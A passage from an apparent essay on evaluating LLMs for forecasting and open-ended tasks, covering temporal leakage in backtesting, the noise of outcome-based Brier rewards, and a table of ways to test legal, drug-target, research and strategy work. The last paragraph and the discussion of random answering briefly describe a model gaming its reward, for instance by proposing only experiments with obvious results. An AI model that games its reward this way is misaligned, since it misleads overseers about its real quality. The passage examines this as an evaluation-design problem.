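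*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), which derives this result, also shows that the usual check for such memories is unreliable. Researchers compare a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends, and treat better scores on the earlier events as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie ran the same comparison on five models, but used only earlier and later events from after their training data ended. The check flagged four of the five for leakage, although they could not have memorised any of the outcomes. Models have more information about the world as it was near the end of their training data than about the world later on. To separate this effect from leakage, researchers need a reference, such as a similar model that cannot have seen the outcomes.

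### Why outcomes make poor rewards

Live questions avoid most of these leaks but take time to resolve. If each training step had to wait a month for outcomes, 100 consecutive steps would take more than eight years. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on a continuous stream of live questions as their outcomes arrive, which works best when many questions resolve quickly.

Outcomes are also noisy. If an event has a true probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

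(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. Suppose the true probability is 70 percent, and one forecaster says 70 percent while another says 60. The first forecaster's score is better by only 0.01 on average, and is worse the 30 percent of the time that the event doesn't happen. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions of this kind. Grading a mathematics problem against a correct answer key has no such noise.

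*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that similar events are often rare, so a model has few chances to learn from them, and that a model can earn rewards without reasoning well. A model that answers yes or no at random will be right half the time, and the outcome does not show whether a correct answer came from good reasoning or luck. More questions reduce this noise, but a company makes only a few large strategic decisions in a decade.

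### Applying the methods to open-ended work

None of these studies tested the kinds of work in the table below, so its entries are suggestions and its times are rough estimates. Hidden or planted material can be used as soon as someone has prepared it.

| Task | What to withhold | What to plant | What to await, and how long | What stays unjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal memo | The ruling in a similar past case | A repealed law among the sources | The court's ruling: months to years, if the parties don't settle | Whether the advice suited the client's aims |
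| Choice of a drug target | An unpublished laboratory result | A false association in the data | A laboratory test: weeks to months; a clinical trial: often years | Whether an untested target would have been better |
| Research plan | The results of a finished but unpublished study | A missing control in a draft the model must review | The experiment's results: months to years, if anyone runs it | Whether the question was worth asking |
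| Company strategy | What happened next in an old, little-known case | Contradictory sales figures in the briefing | Sales: months; market position: years | What another strategy would have achieved |

The methods in every row test only parts of the work. A model that notices the repealed law may still write a poor memo. A court's ruling shows whether the memo predicted the result, but it is an unreliable measure of the memo's quality because the better lawyer can lose.

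Waiting for the outcome also works less well for advice than for forecasts. Whether Tesla delivers a certain number of cars hardly depends on what a bot predicts, so one outcome can grade every forecaster. But if a company follows one of two proposed strategies, it never sees the result of the other. A judge can compare them only by estimating how the other would have turned out, which takes the understanding of business that the outcome was supposed to replace.

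One partial remedy is to ask for forecasts along with the work. A research plan could include the probability that its main experiment will succeed, and several reviewers could forecast the same result before anyone runs the experiment. This might settle some of the disagreements in *TASTE* that came from different expectations about the world. But if forecast accuracy determined the reward, a model could score well by proposing only experiments with obvious results.
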